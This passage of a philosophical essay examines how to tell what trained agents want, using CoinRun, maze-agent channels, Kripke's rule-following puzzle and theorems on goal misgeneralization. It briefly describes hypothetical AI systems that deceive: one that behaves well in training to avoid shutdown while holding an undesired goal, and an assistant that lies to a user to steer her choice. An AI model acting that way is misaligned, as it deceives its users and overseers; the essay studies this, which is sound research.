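But the same result would follow if the channel were pushing the agent toward the corner as a goal, because removing that push would also leave the agent freer to pursue the cheese. The post similarly suggests, as "a wild guess", that the agent first learned to go to the corner, then began to learn about cheese, and that training ended before the old goal had disappeared.

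Removing the cheese from the maze might help distinguish these explanations. If channel 121 is about the path to the cheese, its activity should mostly fall when there is no cheese. If its activity stays high whenever the path to the corner leads up, we seem to have little reason to call it a belief about cheese. However, the agent never encountered a maze without cheese in training, so it might treat the corner as the place where the cheese must be.

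### Channel 55

A dispute about channel 55, one of the channels that track the cheese, raised the same question more directly. Mini and colleagues had described the channel as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader commenting on their online post asked why they didn't say that it simply encodes the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The reader argued that when the cheese moves, the most obvious thing to change is the agent's model of the cheese's location.

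Grietzer replied that each of the cheese-tracking channels seems to make the agent more likely to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. On this account, the channels are more like several separate triggers than a shared map.

Another member of the team answered more generally that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the network's computation draws the agent toward a target that follows the cheese, if there is any. Changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location therefore counts as changing its motivation. The team member added that any motivation has to consist of simpler operations that are not themselves motivations, and expected people to find this strange at first and keep asking where the real motivation was.

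The reader agreed that motivations must consist of simpler operations, but thought the distinction still mattered in practice. If an agent is intelligent and makes complicated plans, changing one of its beliefs won't reliably produce a particular behavior, such as putting red balls in a blue basket. The reader wanted to reserve the word "values" for any parts of an agent that would allow this kind of control. The team member agreed about the limits of editing beliefs, but was more interested in how motivations form than in controlling agents this way.

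Counting the uses a state could have can help show whether it is a belief or a motive. A belief about where the cheese is could serve an agent that wants to eat the cheese, avoid it or guard it, while a motive to seek cheese serves only an agent that wants to eat it. Experimenters could freeze channel 55 and everything before it, then retrain only the later layers so that the agent avoids cheese. If the network learned this quickly and used channel 55 to do it, the channel would look more like a belief.

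The existing evidence leans slightly that way. Raising an activation in one of these channels often failed to draw the agent to places far from its usual route, so something later in the network affects whether the agent acts on the location. Setting channel 55 to zero made the agent pursue the cheese a little less, with no other visible effects. This result fits both readings, because the agent would go to the cheese less often if it wanted the cheese less or if it were less sure where the cheese was.

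Perhaps neither label is right. The maze network needed the location of the cheese only for choosing where to go, so training did not push it to represent "the cheese is here" separately from "go here". If one state serves as both, there may be no fact about whether the agent that walks past the cheese has a weak desire or a poor belief.

### Following a partner that leads the wrong way

CoinRun agents never receive the reward as an input, so they can't detect that missing the coin earns nothing. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that can observe its past reward. It moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gets a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one.

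During training, the agent sometimes had a partner, a program that visited the spheres in the correct order and could disappear partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone. It never received a reward for the act of following, though part of its training required it to predict the partner's position.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a very bad order. The agent kept following it, accumulated penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moves at random. It still found its way around the obstacles, so it hadn't lost its skills. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. They describe its goal as imitating the demonstration. Nobody had designed this agent to show goal misgeneralization.

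If the agent still wants to visit the spheres in the correct order, it must believe that the partner knows the order, despite the penalties. Suppose it begins 99.9 percent sure that the partner is reliable. It expects following a reliable partner to lead to a penalty 5 percent of the time, because of its own slips, and following an anti-expert to do so 95 percent of the time. Each penalty then divides the odds that the partner is reliable by 19. After three penalties in a row, the agent's confidence should have fallen to about 13 percent. To stay above 50 percent after ten, it would have had to begin with odds of more than 6 trillion to one.

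It is therefore hard to defend the claim that the agent is mistaken about the partner if the agent understands what a penalty means. But it may not understand this. Shah and colleagues write that it would be straightforward "in principle" for the agent to realize that it is visiting the wrong places. However, the network may not use the reward even though it is available, just as a coin on the screen may not affect how a CoinRun agent moves. Following the partner always worked in training, so the agent had little need to attend to its reward while the partner was there.

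The agent might also expect that following the partner through early penalties will lead to more reward later. Nothing in training supports this, because following the partner had never involved early losses.

Researchers could test whether the agent understands penalties by seeing how it responds to them when it is alone. If it changes course after a penalty when alone, but not when following a partner, it can use the information, and "follow the partner" becomes a much better description of its goal. If it never changes course, following the anti-expert is weak evidence of what it wants. Shah and colleagues can classify the case without this test because their definition of a goal doesn't require a desire.

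### Letting training history decide

All these explanations take an agent's current behavior and internal states as the main evidence. Some philosophers think that the content of a mental state depends on its history instead. A frog will snap at almost any small, dark, moving thing, including a pellet that an experimenter throws, which raises the question of whether its brain represents flies or just small, dark, moving things. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), which argues against applying history-based theories to AI, explains the standard answer. If a kind of brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce because it carried information about flies, the same activity in today's frogs represents flies, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

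On this argument, the CoinRun agent's goal is the coin, because touching the coin caused the reward in training, and its run to the bare wall is an error. This would decide between the coin and the wall as the agent's goal without any test levels. If only the coin had been removed from an ordinary level, the agent would have earned nothing, whereas it would still have earned the full reward if only the wall had been removed.

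The philosopher Fred Dretske developed a version of this view for learning within one animal's lifetime. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) illustrates it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When red pellets are in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. Pecking in that state brings food, so learning connects the state to pecking. For Dretske, the state comes to represent red pellets because its correlation with them is part of why learning gave it control over pecking.

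Butlin argues that this isn't enough to make something an agent. AlexNet, a network that labels images, also learns to respond selectively to pandas, but it isn't pursuing anything. Butlin adds that the learning process must be sensitive to how an output affects later inputs and rewards, as it is in reinforcement learning. There, an action that earns nothing now can become more likely because it leads to a reward several steps later. On this account, a system has goals when we can explain its outputs by how they tend to increase its reward over whole episodes.

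The account covers the agents in these experiments, even though most were no longer learning when researchers tested them. Butlin holds that a system with frozen weights is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. On this account, a network that learned only to copy that system's moves would not be an agent, even if it behaved identically. Butlin doesn't say which outcome the CoinRun agent pursues, and notes that the account isn't about having a goal in mind. But if learning from reward gives an agent its goal, one could easily conclude that the goal is whatever the reward was for.

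Rewarding square 5 in the corridor would have produced the same network as rewarding the coin. On the historical view, one of these identical networks has the coin as its goal and the other has square 5, even though they would make the same move in every situation. The view would also make goal misgeneralization impossible, because every apparent case would count as a mistake by the agent, however competently and persistently it pursued something else.

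### The same tie in the past

A more basic objection is that training history may not select one goal either. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) describes a bird with a state that controls its eating movements. While the bird was learning, this state correlated to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey, and small, dark, moving specks. Learning from reward is sensitive only to how well each of these correlates with reward, and all four correlate with it.

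Buckner presents this as a dilemma for Dretske. If a state represents only what it correlated with perfectly during learning, its content may be definite, but the animal can make mistakes only outside the conditions it learned in. That is unrealistic, because animals also make mistakes while they learn. If a weaker correlation is enough, mistakes during learning are possible, but the state correlates with too many things.

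In CoinRun, even the strict version does not decide between the coin and the end wall. The two always appeared together in ordinary training, so a state that responded to one would have carried perfect information about the other. A defender of the historical view can reply that only the coin caused the reward. This reply works better for the coin than for the fly, because the coin and the wall are separate objects, whereas a fly and a small, dark, moving speck are the same object under two descriptions.

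However, the reply leaves open how to describe the cause. Every object that produced a reward in training was at once a coin, a coin beside a wall and a round yellow object at the right-hand end. The rule in the game's code refers only to the coin, but the learning process had no access to the code. If we use the code to choose the description, we are relying on the designers again, and what did affect learning fits all three descriptions equally well.

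Buckner's own proposal is that a representation is about whatever the system would come to track better as it learned from its failed predictions. Error then depends on the agent's ability to detect it. The agent in Tree Gridworld, which never stops learning, could perhaps count as having corrected a mistake when it stopped destroying its forests. The proposal is less helpful for a frozen CoinRun agent. If the agent resumed learning on levels with displaced coins, it would probably come to track coins, but on ordinary levels nothing would make it change. Whether it was mistaken therefore depends on which levels we assume it would learn on.

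*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* recommends looking at present use, so that a system has the function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that, whatever happened in training. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict the next word. The parts of a system get their functions from what they contribute to the whole. The minerals in ancient Roman concrete had the function of resisting fractures in seawater, although no Roman knew about them. The argument for this approach is that researchers who examine networks usually want to know how they perform in their current tasks and why they fail.

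This view explains failure well. If people use the maze agent to fetch cheese, a channel that sends it to the corner is malfunctioning. But the view doesn't explain what the agent itself wants. Someone who uses the same network to demonstrate goal misgeneralization needs the agent to miss the cheese, so for that purpose the channel works well. The network can therefore acquire a new function without any change in its weights, behavior or dispositions. A theory of the agent's own goals has to be based on something that depends more on the agent and less on how people use it.

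### Changing what the agent knows

The most useful further tests would change an agent's information without changing what it could want. An agent with a mistaken belief should act differently once it has better information, but an agent with a different goal has no reason to.

One option is to let the agent give up something of value to learn where the coin is. In the corridor where the episode stops at either end, an agent that wants the coin estimates that it has a 90 percent chance of getting it. If it could first learn for certain where the coin was, it would expect to get it every time, so it should give up as much as a tenth of the coin's value to find out. An agent that wants only the right end should give up nothing. The agent would first have to learn how to get information, preferably with objects other than coins, so that this training didn't also teach it to pursue displaced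 coins.

One could test this inside the network by giving the agent clearer information about where the cheese is. The edits to the cheese-tracking channels come close to this. They failed to draw the agent to many distant places, which counts somewhat against the idea that it merely has trouble locating the cheese. Editing the last layers would be less informative, because a strong enough change there would move the agent toward the cheese whether it had been mistaken or had wanted something else.

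Tests are easier to run on language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When they gave it sums with no unknowns, it often asked a needless question first. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, for example, it asked what 6 was. They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering, but it might instead have mistaken 6 for an unknown. To test this, a user could reply that 6 is 7. If the model still answered 8, that would suggest it had not mistaken 6 for an unknown. An answer of 9 would be harder to interpret, because the model might just be using the value the user gave it.

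The clearest evidence of a wrong goal would be behavior that makes sense only if the agent knows what its user wants. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for Alice and her friends. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. The assistant knows she would prefer one, but it presses her to go to a restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. A mistake about her preferences can't explain this, because the assistant would have no reason to deceive her if it thought she already wanted to go. The agents in CoinRun and the mazes can't reveal what they know in a comparable way, so the evidence has to come from how they respond to new information and from what happens inside their networks.

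## What behavior outside training shows about the goal during training

Experimenters move the coin after training has ended, usually with the weights frozen. The network that runs past the coin in the test therefore has the same weights it had when training ended, and it would have been just as likely to run past the coin then if someone had shown it the same images. This is the strongest reply to the argument that a tie leaves the agent's goal indeterminate. The two goals tie on the situations the agent met in training, but the agent also has dispositions for situations it never met, and the goals may not tie on those.

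In the five-square corridor, training covers only a small part of what the agent is disposed to do, because it uses only the four of the twenty possible arrangements of agent and coin that have the coin on square 5. "Reach the coin" and "reach square 5" require the same move in the ten arrangements where the coin is to the agent's right, and different moves in the ten where it is to the agent's left. If the network would head for square 5 in all of those last ten, it had that disposition before anyone tested it, just as a sugar cube is soluble before anyone puts it in water.

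Lewis counts such facts among the physical facts that fix what Karl wants. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers allows for them in networks by distinguishing attitudes that are active at a given moment from *dispositional* ones, which are usually inactive, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, activations would encode the active attitudes and weights the dispositional ones. A preference for square 5 over a coin on square 1 could exist in the weights without ever having affected a move.

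### An open training setup and an open agent

The claim that the training setup leaves open which agent will result is easily confused with the claim that a particular finished agent has no determinate goal. Shah and colleagues' description of misgeneralization supports only the first claim. Two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data and differ on the test data. Inductive bias and chance determine which of them training finds, but each setting is completely definite.

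*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) reports the difference in small language models. The models learned grammatical rules rather than goals, but their training data likewise fit two rules equally well. In one task, a model had to turn a statement into a question. It could move the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or move the main clause's auxiliary verb (the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English). Both rules gave the same answer for every training question. For the test sentence "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

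Qin and colleagues trained 50 models on each version of the data, changing only the random seed. All of them answered new questions of the ambiguous kind perfectly. The models also practiced repeating sentences, and the researchers varied the grammar of those sentences. When none of the sentences had a clause interrupting the main clause, all 50 models failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all of the sentences had one, the models strongly favored that rule. Some mixtures of the two kinds of sentence could lead to either rule, depending on the seed. Each model whose behavior on the test sentences had stabilized had clearly learned one rule, with some getting every test question right and others getting every one wrong.

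Other models never stabilized. Their scores on the test sentences rose and fell between copies saved every 2,000 steps over 300,000 steps of training, while their performance on the training questions stayed steady. This exposes a gap in the reply from dispositions, because testing the finished network shows what it was disposed to do when training ended, but not what earlier versions would have done, even if they behaved identically in training. An agent could have been heading for the coin halfway through training and for square 5 at the end without behaving differently in any training corridor. Finding out what it was disposed to do earlier requires testing copies saved at the time, as Shah and colleagues did in Tree Gridworld.

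An unstable model also has definite dispositions at each moment, but they may not match either of the experimenter's two candidate rules. Definite dispositions therefore do not guarantee a definite choice between those rules.

### When different tests favor different goals

The first objection to the reply is that different tests may point to different goals. This is mostly harmless in CoinRun, because the second test narrowed the answer from the first without contradicting it. The test with the moved coin supported "reach the end wall" and "move right" equally well, and the test with the permeable wall then gave evidence against staying at the wall.

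A real conflict requires choices that no single set of preferences can explain. The scores that Brown and Young gave to objects make such conflicts measurable, because they imply that an agent's odds must multiply:

odds of A over C = (odds of A over B) × (odds of B over C)

For example, suppose an agent picks a red cross over a blue cross at odds of 3 to 1 and a blue cross over a red ring at odds of 4 to 1. It should then pick the red cross over the ring at 12 to 1, or about 92 percent of the time. If it picks the ring half the time, no set of scores fits all three tests. Brown and Young's agents approximately satisfied the condition.

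The maze agent trained with cheese in a 5×5 region is a harder case, because how strongly it is drawn to the cheese depends on the maze. Its dispositions are still definite, so the reply refutes the claim that there is no fact about what the agent would do. But more tests of the same kind may not settle whether it has several goals, one conditional goal or neither.

The objection also raises the question of which dispositions count. A CoinRun network shown a screen of random dots will output some move, but nobody would take that move as evidence of its goal. When Shah and colleagues turned their sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which showed only that its skills had failed. A test gives evidence about an agent's goal if the agent remains competent in it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked this by also scoring their agents on the rival goal, which they had never used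 in training. The scores suggested that agents that failed at the intended goal, in levels that distinguish the two goals, had kept enough skill to pursue the rival one.

### Kripke's problem for a policy

A deeper objection is that even all of a network's dispositions together may not single out one goal. It comes from Kripke's puzzle about adding and "quadding", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes. One answer to the puzzle is that a person means addition if she is disposed to give the sum of whatever numbers come up. Kripke's skeptic replies by redefining quaddition to match addition for every pair of numbers small enough for her to have any disposition to add them, and to give 5 for larger pairs. Her dispositions then fit both functions.

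At first, a policy's dispositions seem more complete than a person's. The CoinRun agent sees 64×64 pixels, each with three color values from 0 to 255, so there are 256^12,288 possible pictures, a number with about 29,600 digits. An agent without memory responds to each picture separately, so its dispositions form a finite table with no gaps. A person's dispositions do have gaps, because people give up on numbers that are too long to read.

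Goals are about coins and mazes themselves, and some mazes are too large to fit into a picture that the network can use. The goals "reach the cheese" and "reach the cheese in any maze small enough to show on the screen, and the bottom-left corner in any larger maze" call for the same behavior in every maze the network could ever see. Neither tests nor further training data could therefore show which of the two goals the network has.

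Lewis's answer is that the goal with the change in it is less natural. Kripke rejected a similar appeal to simplicity because simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about the facts, while the skeptic denies that there is a fact to form hypotheses about. This criticism does not apply to Lewis in the same way, because on his view naturalness helps make an interpretation correct and is not just a sign that it is. Someone who rejects Lewis's view has to accept the tie or find another way to break it. Even then, the tie gives no special reason to doubt that networks have goals, since the same argument applies to people doing addition.

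*Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), a chapter on Kripke's criticism of functionalism, presents the more practical form of the problem, which concerns mistakes, for physical computers. Every real machine sometimes breaks down. But we can call something a breakdown only if we know which function the machine is supposed to compute, since the same event could be the normal operation of a machine that computes a different function. To find out which function it computes, we have to set its breakdowns aside, which requires already knowing the function.

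Suppose the corridor network moves toward the coin in 18 of the 20 arrangements and away from it in the other two. One interpreter says that it wants the coin and slipped twice. Another says that it wants the coin except in those two arrangements, and never slips. If we average over all possible slip rates, as Orseau and colleagues did in their gridworld, the first interpretation gives this pattern a probability of 1 in 3,990. The second interpreter has to specify how many exceptions there are (21 possibilities, from 0 to 20) and which arrangements they are (190 possible pairs). Since 21 × 190 is also 3,990, a single run through the arrangements favors neither interpretation.

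Repeating the test can separate them. If the same two arrangements go wrong in ten runs out of ten, random slips become a very poor explanation, while the list of exceptions is no longer than before. But a regular failure could still be a defect in an agent whose goal is the coin. For example, the network might be unable to detect the coin in those two pictures. An experimenter could redraw the coin more clearly or trace how the network processes it. These tests rely on assumptions about what the parts of the network do, so they are still partly circular, but they make some interpretations much harder to maintain than others.

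The encyclopedia article also describes a requirement, which many philosophers draw from Kripke, that what someone means must determine what would be correct for her to say. Facts about what she would say do not seem to determine this. Goals raise a milder version of this difficulty, because it must be possible to fail at a goal. If an agent's goal were whatever it is disposed to bring about, it could never fail. The reply from dispositions therefore needs an account of which dispositions express the goal and which interfere with it. Lewis's combination of fit, charity and naturalness is one such account.

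### Revealing a goal or extending it

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes the common-sense view, which the skeptic attacks, that people meant something specific by their words in the past and that those meanings determine how to use the words correctly now. On this view, using a word in a new case is not "an unjustified leap in the dark". The reply from dispositions takes a similar view of goals. A third objection is that a goal may not have covered the new case. If so, the test would extend the goal rather than reveal it.

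Even if a child who learned "dog" from household pets would call a wolf a dog, the word as she understood it may not have applied to wolves before she saw one. She might pause, notice the teeth and decide on the spot. Similarly, an agent that had only ever found coins beside the right-hand wall may have had a goal that was neither about coins in general nor about the wall in general.

Unlike the child, who can change her mind as she looks at the wolf, a frozen network without memory always produces the same probabilities from the same picture. So if a test extends such a network's goal, it does so only in the sense that we apply a description to a case the description did not clearly cover. Other systems can change during a test. An agent with memory carries information from one step to the next, and a language model's behavior depends on everything in its prompt. A long test might therefore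 give these systems a goal they did not have at the start, even though their weights stay the same. Experimenters can reduce this risk by looking at the first few choices and by restarting the system before each test.

The best way to judge whether a frozen network's disposition belongs to the goal it had in training is to check whether the same internal process operated in training and in the test. Suppose a group of channels drives the agent to the right when the coin is behind it. An experimenter could disable those channels and run the agent on ordinary training levels. If the agent no longer reached the end, the process behind the test behavior was also guiding it in training. If it did just as well, the channels may have been inactive in training, or another part of the network may have taken over after they were disabled, so the experimenter would also have to record the channels'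 activity.

Brown and Young's results favor continuity. The researchers could predict choices between new objects fairly well from the agents' training histories, which would be surprising if each new situation prompted an arbitrary extension. Still, predictability doesn't show that an agent wanted the new objects during training. An agent trained on red crosses may have been disposed to prefer a green cross to a green ring, but it would be odd to count that preference among its goals before it had seen anything green. It is more natural to say that the agent responded to crosses, and that this explains its behavior both during and after training.

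### Goals that depend on the setting

Shah and colleagues avoid most of these problems by making goals relative to a setting. They distinguish the *ideal objective* that the designers have in mind, the *design objective* that they use to score the system, and the *revealed objective* that best describes what happens. The revealed objective can differ between training and testing, so there is no single revealed objective.

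This definition leaves no puzzle about which goal the corridor agent had all along, because it depends only on which goals fit the agent's behavior in a given setting. It also doesn't require the agent to have changed between settings. It resembles Lewis's more daring option in that the agent counts as having every goal that ties for best fit in training.

However, Shah and colleagues need a stronger notion of a goal for the case that worries them most. They compare two imaginary AI systems, both very knowledgeable. One does its task as its designers intended. The other has an undesired goal but knows that its designers may shut it down if it behaves badly. The two behave identically during training, so the definition gives them the same training goals. In the example, though, the deceptive system already has a different goal during training and behaves well because of it. This difference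 must lie in the system's dispositions or in the processes that produce its behavior, so it can't be relative to the setting. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest examining those processes to select systems that produce good outputs "for good reasons".

The definition works well for deciding whether a failure has occurred, but it does not address what an agent wanted during training. The deceptive system is one example of why someone might want to know that.

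### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, from behavior or from internal states. On the behavioral side, they criticize a measure that treats a system as directed toward a goal to the extent that assuming it optimizes for that goal predicts its choices well. In one of their examples, a maze contains no cheese, so every route is equally good for getting cheese, and such measures can't distinguish a mouse that is searching hard from one that is wandering. They raise a similar problem for a stone that can't move, whatever it is supposed to want.

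These cases are a reason not to rely on a single environment. They are less of a problem for a measure that covers many mazes, because the searching mouse and the wandering mouse behave differently when the cheese is put back.

It is harder to tell exactly which cheese a mouse wants, and when. Any goal defined by a list of conditions has a more specific alternative that adds another, so an experimenter can't test every possible condition. A tennis player, for example, might want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

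The reply from dispositions handles many of these pairs, because two different goals usually call for different behavior somewhere. If an extra condition makes a difference that the agent can detect, there is a fact about how it would respond, whether or not anyone checks. If the condition makes no difference in any possible situation, the two descriptions state the same goal. The difficult pairs are goals that really differ, but in a way the agent can't detect. Suppose an experimenter replaces the coin with a decoy that looks identical and does nothing. Reaching the decoy satisfies "reach something that looks like this" but not "reach a coin". The network receives the same picture and makes the same move as it would with a real coin, so its dispositions can't favor either goal.

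Rajcic and Søgaard's example of this kind is a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They use it to argue that internal states can't fully determine a goal, because a goal depends partly on the environment. That is a reason to look at the environment as well as the network, but not to think that the goal depends on the observer, since facts about which yellow things are cheese are as objective as facts about weights.

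Rajcic and Søgaard add that different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms, so there may be no internal pattern common to every system that seeks cheese. To illustrate the problem, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network, to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

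The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. We could test a network on examples from both tasks and see which ones it classified well. If that reveals the task, the weights contained the answer, because they determine how the network classifies each example. If it doesn't, the two groups of networks may not differ in any way that matters. In both cases, the probes' failure shows how hard it is to read raw weights across many networks. A given network could still contain something to find, just as mercury and digital thermometers each register a particular temperature even though they work by different means.

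The most defensible part of Rajcic and Søgaard's position is that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the formal model someone has chosen for it. This is right, and it explains why a short list of candidate goals can produce a confident wrong answer. But once someone has chosen the model, how well it fits is not a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state the assumptions. They would prefer to simulate many interacting agents and study how goal-directed behavior arises, without assuming that a goal inside each agent causes it.

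### Logging what a network wants

Many researchers expect that inner structure can settle what an agent wants, at least when its behavior fits several goals equally well. The most ambitious version of this idea is Chalmers's proposal for *thought logging*, a system that would record an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move and finally the move itself. For the corridor agent, the first entry would have to be either "reach the coin" or "reach square 5".

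Chalmers presents the project as a version of Lewis's question about Karl. Davidson's interpreter had only behavior as evidence, whereas an interpreter of a network would start from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings.

Existing methods are much better at finding beliefs than goals. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to read the positions of the tiles from its activations. When the researchers changed the activations so that a black tile read as white, the network made moves that suited the changed board. This worked because the researchers knew where the tiles were and could train the probes on correct answers. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend probing to goals without independent information about those goals.

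In CoinRun, a researcher could get labeled examples by training some agents to pursue coins and others to go right, using levels that separate the two goals. A probe might learn to tell these agents apart. But the labels would come from the agents' behavior outside ordinary training, so the probe would extend that evidence rather than replace it. The probe might also fail on the original agent, which could work differently inside.

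Decoys and look-alikes cause less trouble for a log than one might expect. Chalmers allows a log to include facts about the environment or to be restricted to *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside the system. A narrow log would record the goal of reaching the round yellow thing without specifying whether it has to be a coin. This is less precise but predicts the agent's moves equally well.

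The 2026 conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* objects that there may be no unique sequence of attitudes to log. It places Chalmers's project in the tradition of Quine and Davidson, in which a system's attitudes are those that best make sense of its behavior and internal organization. Several incompatible sets might do this equally well, and the log's contents would then depend on choices the interpreter made in advance. The abstract concludes that we must either give up this approach to attitudes or justify constraints strict enough to leave a single interpretation.

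If such ties arise, the objection is sound, but it does not show that they do arise for a given network. Underdetermination by the evidence is not enough to show that there may be nothing for the log to recover. A tie must also remain given all the computational facts. Chalmers also doesn't rely only on interpretations that make sense of behavior. A state may represent the coin partly because it carries information about the coin, which is the kind of additional constraint the abstract requires. Where a tie does remain, a log could record only what the tied interpretations have in common, as on Lewis's cautious option, and would then be correct but incomplete.

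### What the 2026 theorem assumes

Friedl and colleagues prove that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. Their theorem might seem to show that such an agent has a definite goal that training concealed. The proof is short:

1. Take an agent that acts optimally for the rival goal under every possible distribution.
2. The training environment is ambiguous, so the agent's policies are also optimal for the intended goal under every training distribution.
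3. By assumption, training may produce any agent that is optimal for the intended goal there, so it may produce this one.
4. Under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for the rival goal does very badly at the intended goal, so this agent misgeneralizes.

The theorem shows that an agent can be fully determinate elsewhere despite a tie in training, so indeterminacy doesn't follow from the tie alone. It doesn't show that agents trained in ambiguous environments have determinate goals, because the construction includes a definite goal from the first step.

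The word "may" in the theorem refers to what the developers know. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. They represent the training algorithm itself as a function that takes a starting agent and a set of data and returns one trained agent, but the developers can't tell which agent that will be.

Their definition of misgeneralization doesn't identify a unique goal either. It requires the agent to act optimally for some other goal on the new distributions, and several goals can meet that condition at once. For example, "reach square 5" and "move right" both meet it when the corridor agent ignores a coin on square 1. If two goals have the same best policies under every distribution, developers couldn't distinguish them by adding more distributions.

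The definition of an agent also allows more than a trained network can do. Friedl and colleagues let an agent have a different policy for each distribution, as if it knew how its environment had changed, but a frozen network has one policy and has to rely on what it observes. The definition also considers only behavior, so two networks that have the same policies everywhere count as the same agent even if only one of them has an internal state that tracks the coin. The framework therefore can't be used to decide whether inner structure matters, and Friedl and colleagues say they want to avoid controversial claims about AI minds.

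Friedl and colleagues developed the theorem for the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to train an AI system to report what it believes about matters its developers can't check. In one example, an engineer labels computer code as correct or incorrect, and a system learns to predict the labels. If the engineer never makes a mistake in training, the goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" score equally well. The second goal leads the system to give wrong answers about code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer does make mistakes in training and the system can learn to predict them, the second goal scores better, even though it is the wrong one. Friedl and colleagues prove that every system that performs optimally will then give the answers the engineer would give.

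### Which premise each position rejects

The premises of the numbered argument for indeterminacy are that (1) the rival goals fit the agent's behavior equally well, (2) charity favors neither, (3) the goals are equally natural, and (4) nothing else determines which goal an agent has. The positions differ mainly on premises 1 and 4.

| Position | Premise rejected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reply from dispositions | 1 | What the agent would do elsewhere counts as behavior |
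| Friedl and colleagues | 1, if the goals have different best policies somewhere | Their definition of an agent includes its policy under every distribution |
| Lewis, on goals that change in unseen mazes | 3 | Such goals are less natural |
| Inner structure settles the matter | 4 | Internal processes can favor one goal when behavior does not |
| Chalmers | 4 | Both the information that states carry and their use help fix their content |
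| *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* | none, unless someone justifies stricter constraints | Several interpretations may satisfy the existing ones |
| Rajcic and Søgaard | none | Goals always have finer rivals, and internal states do not settle them |
| Kripke's skeptic | none | Neither dispositions nor simplicity can single out one rule |

On Elliott's reading of Lewis, someone who thinks a network's inner structure determines its goal rejects premise 1 instead of premise 4. The same experiments on the network's internals would still decide the question.

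Shah and colleagues' position doesn't fit into the table. They can accept that the coin and square 5 tie in the training setting and still deny that the agent's goal there is indeterminate, because on their definition it has both goals. They can also decline the question of which goal it had apart from any setting. The other positions all assume that this question makes sense, including those on which it has no answer.
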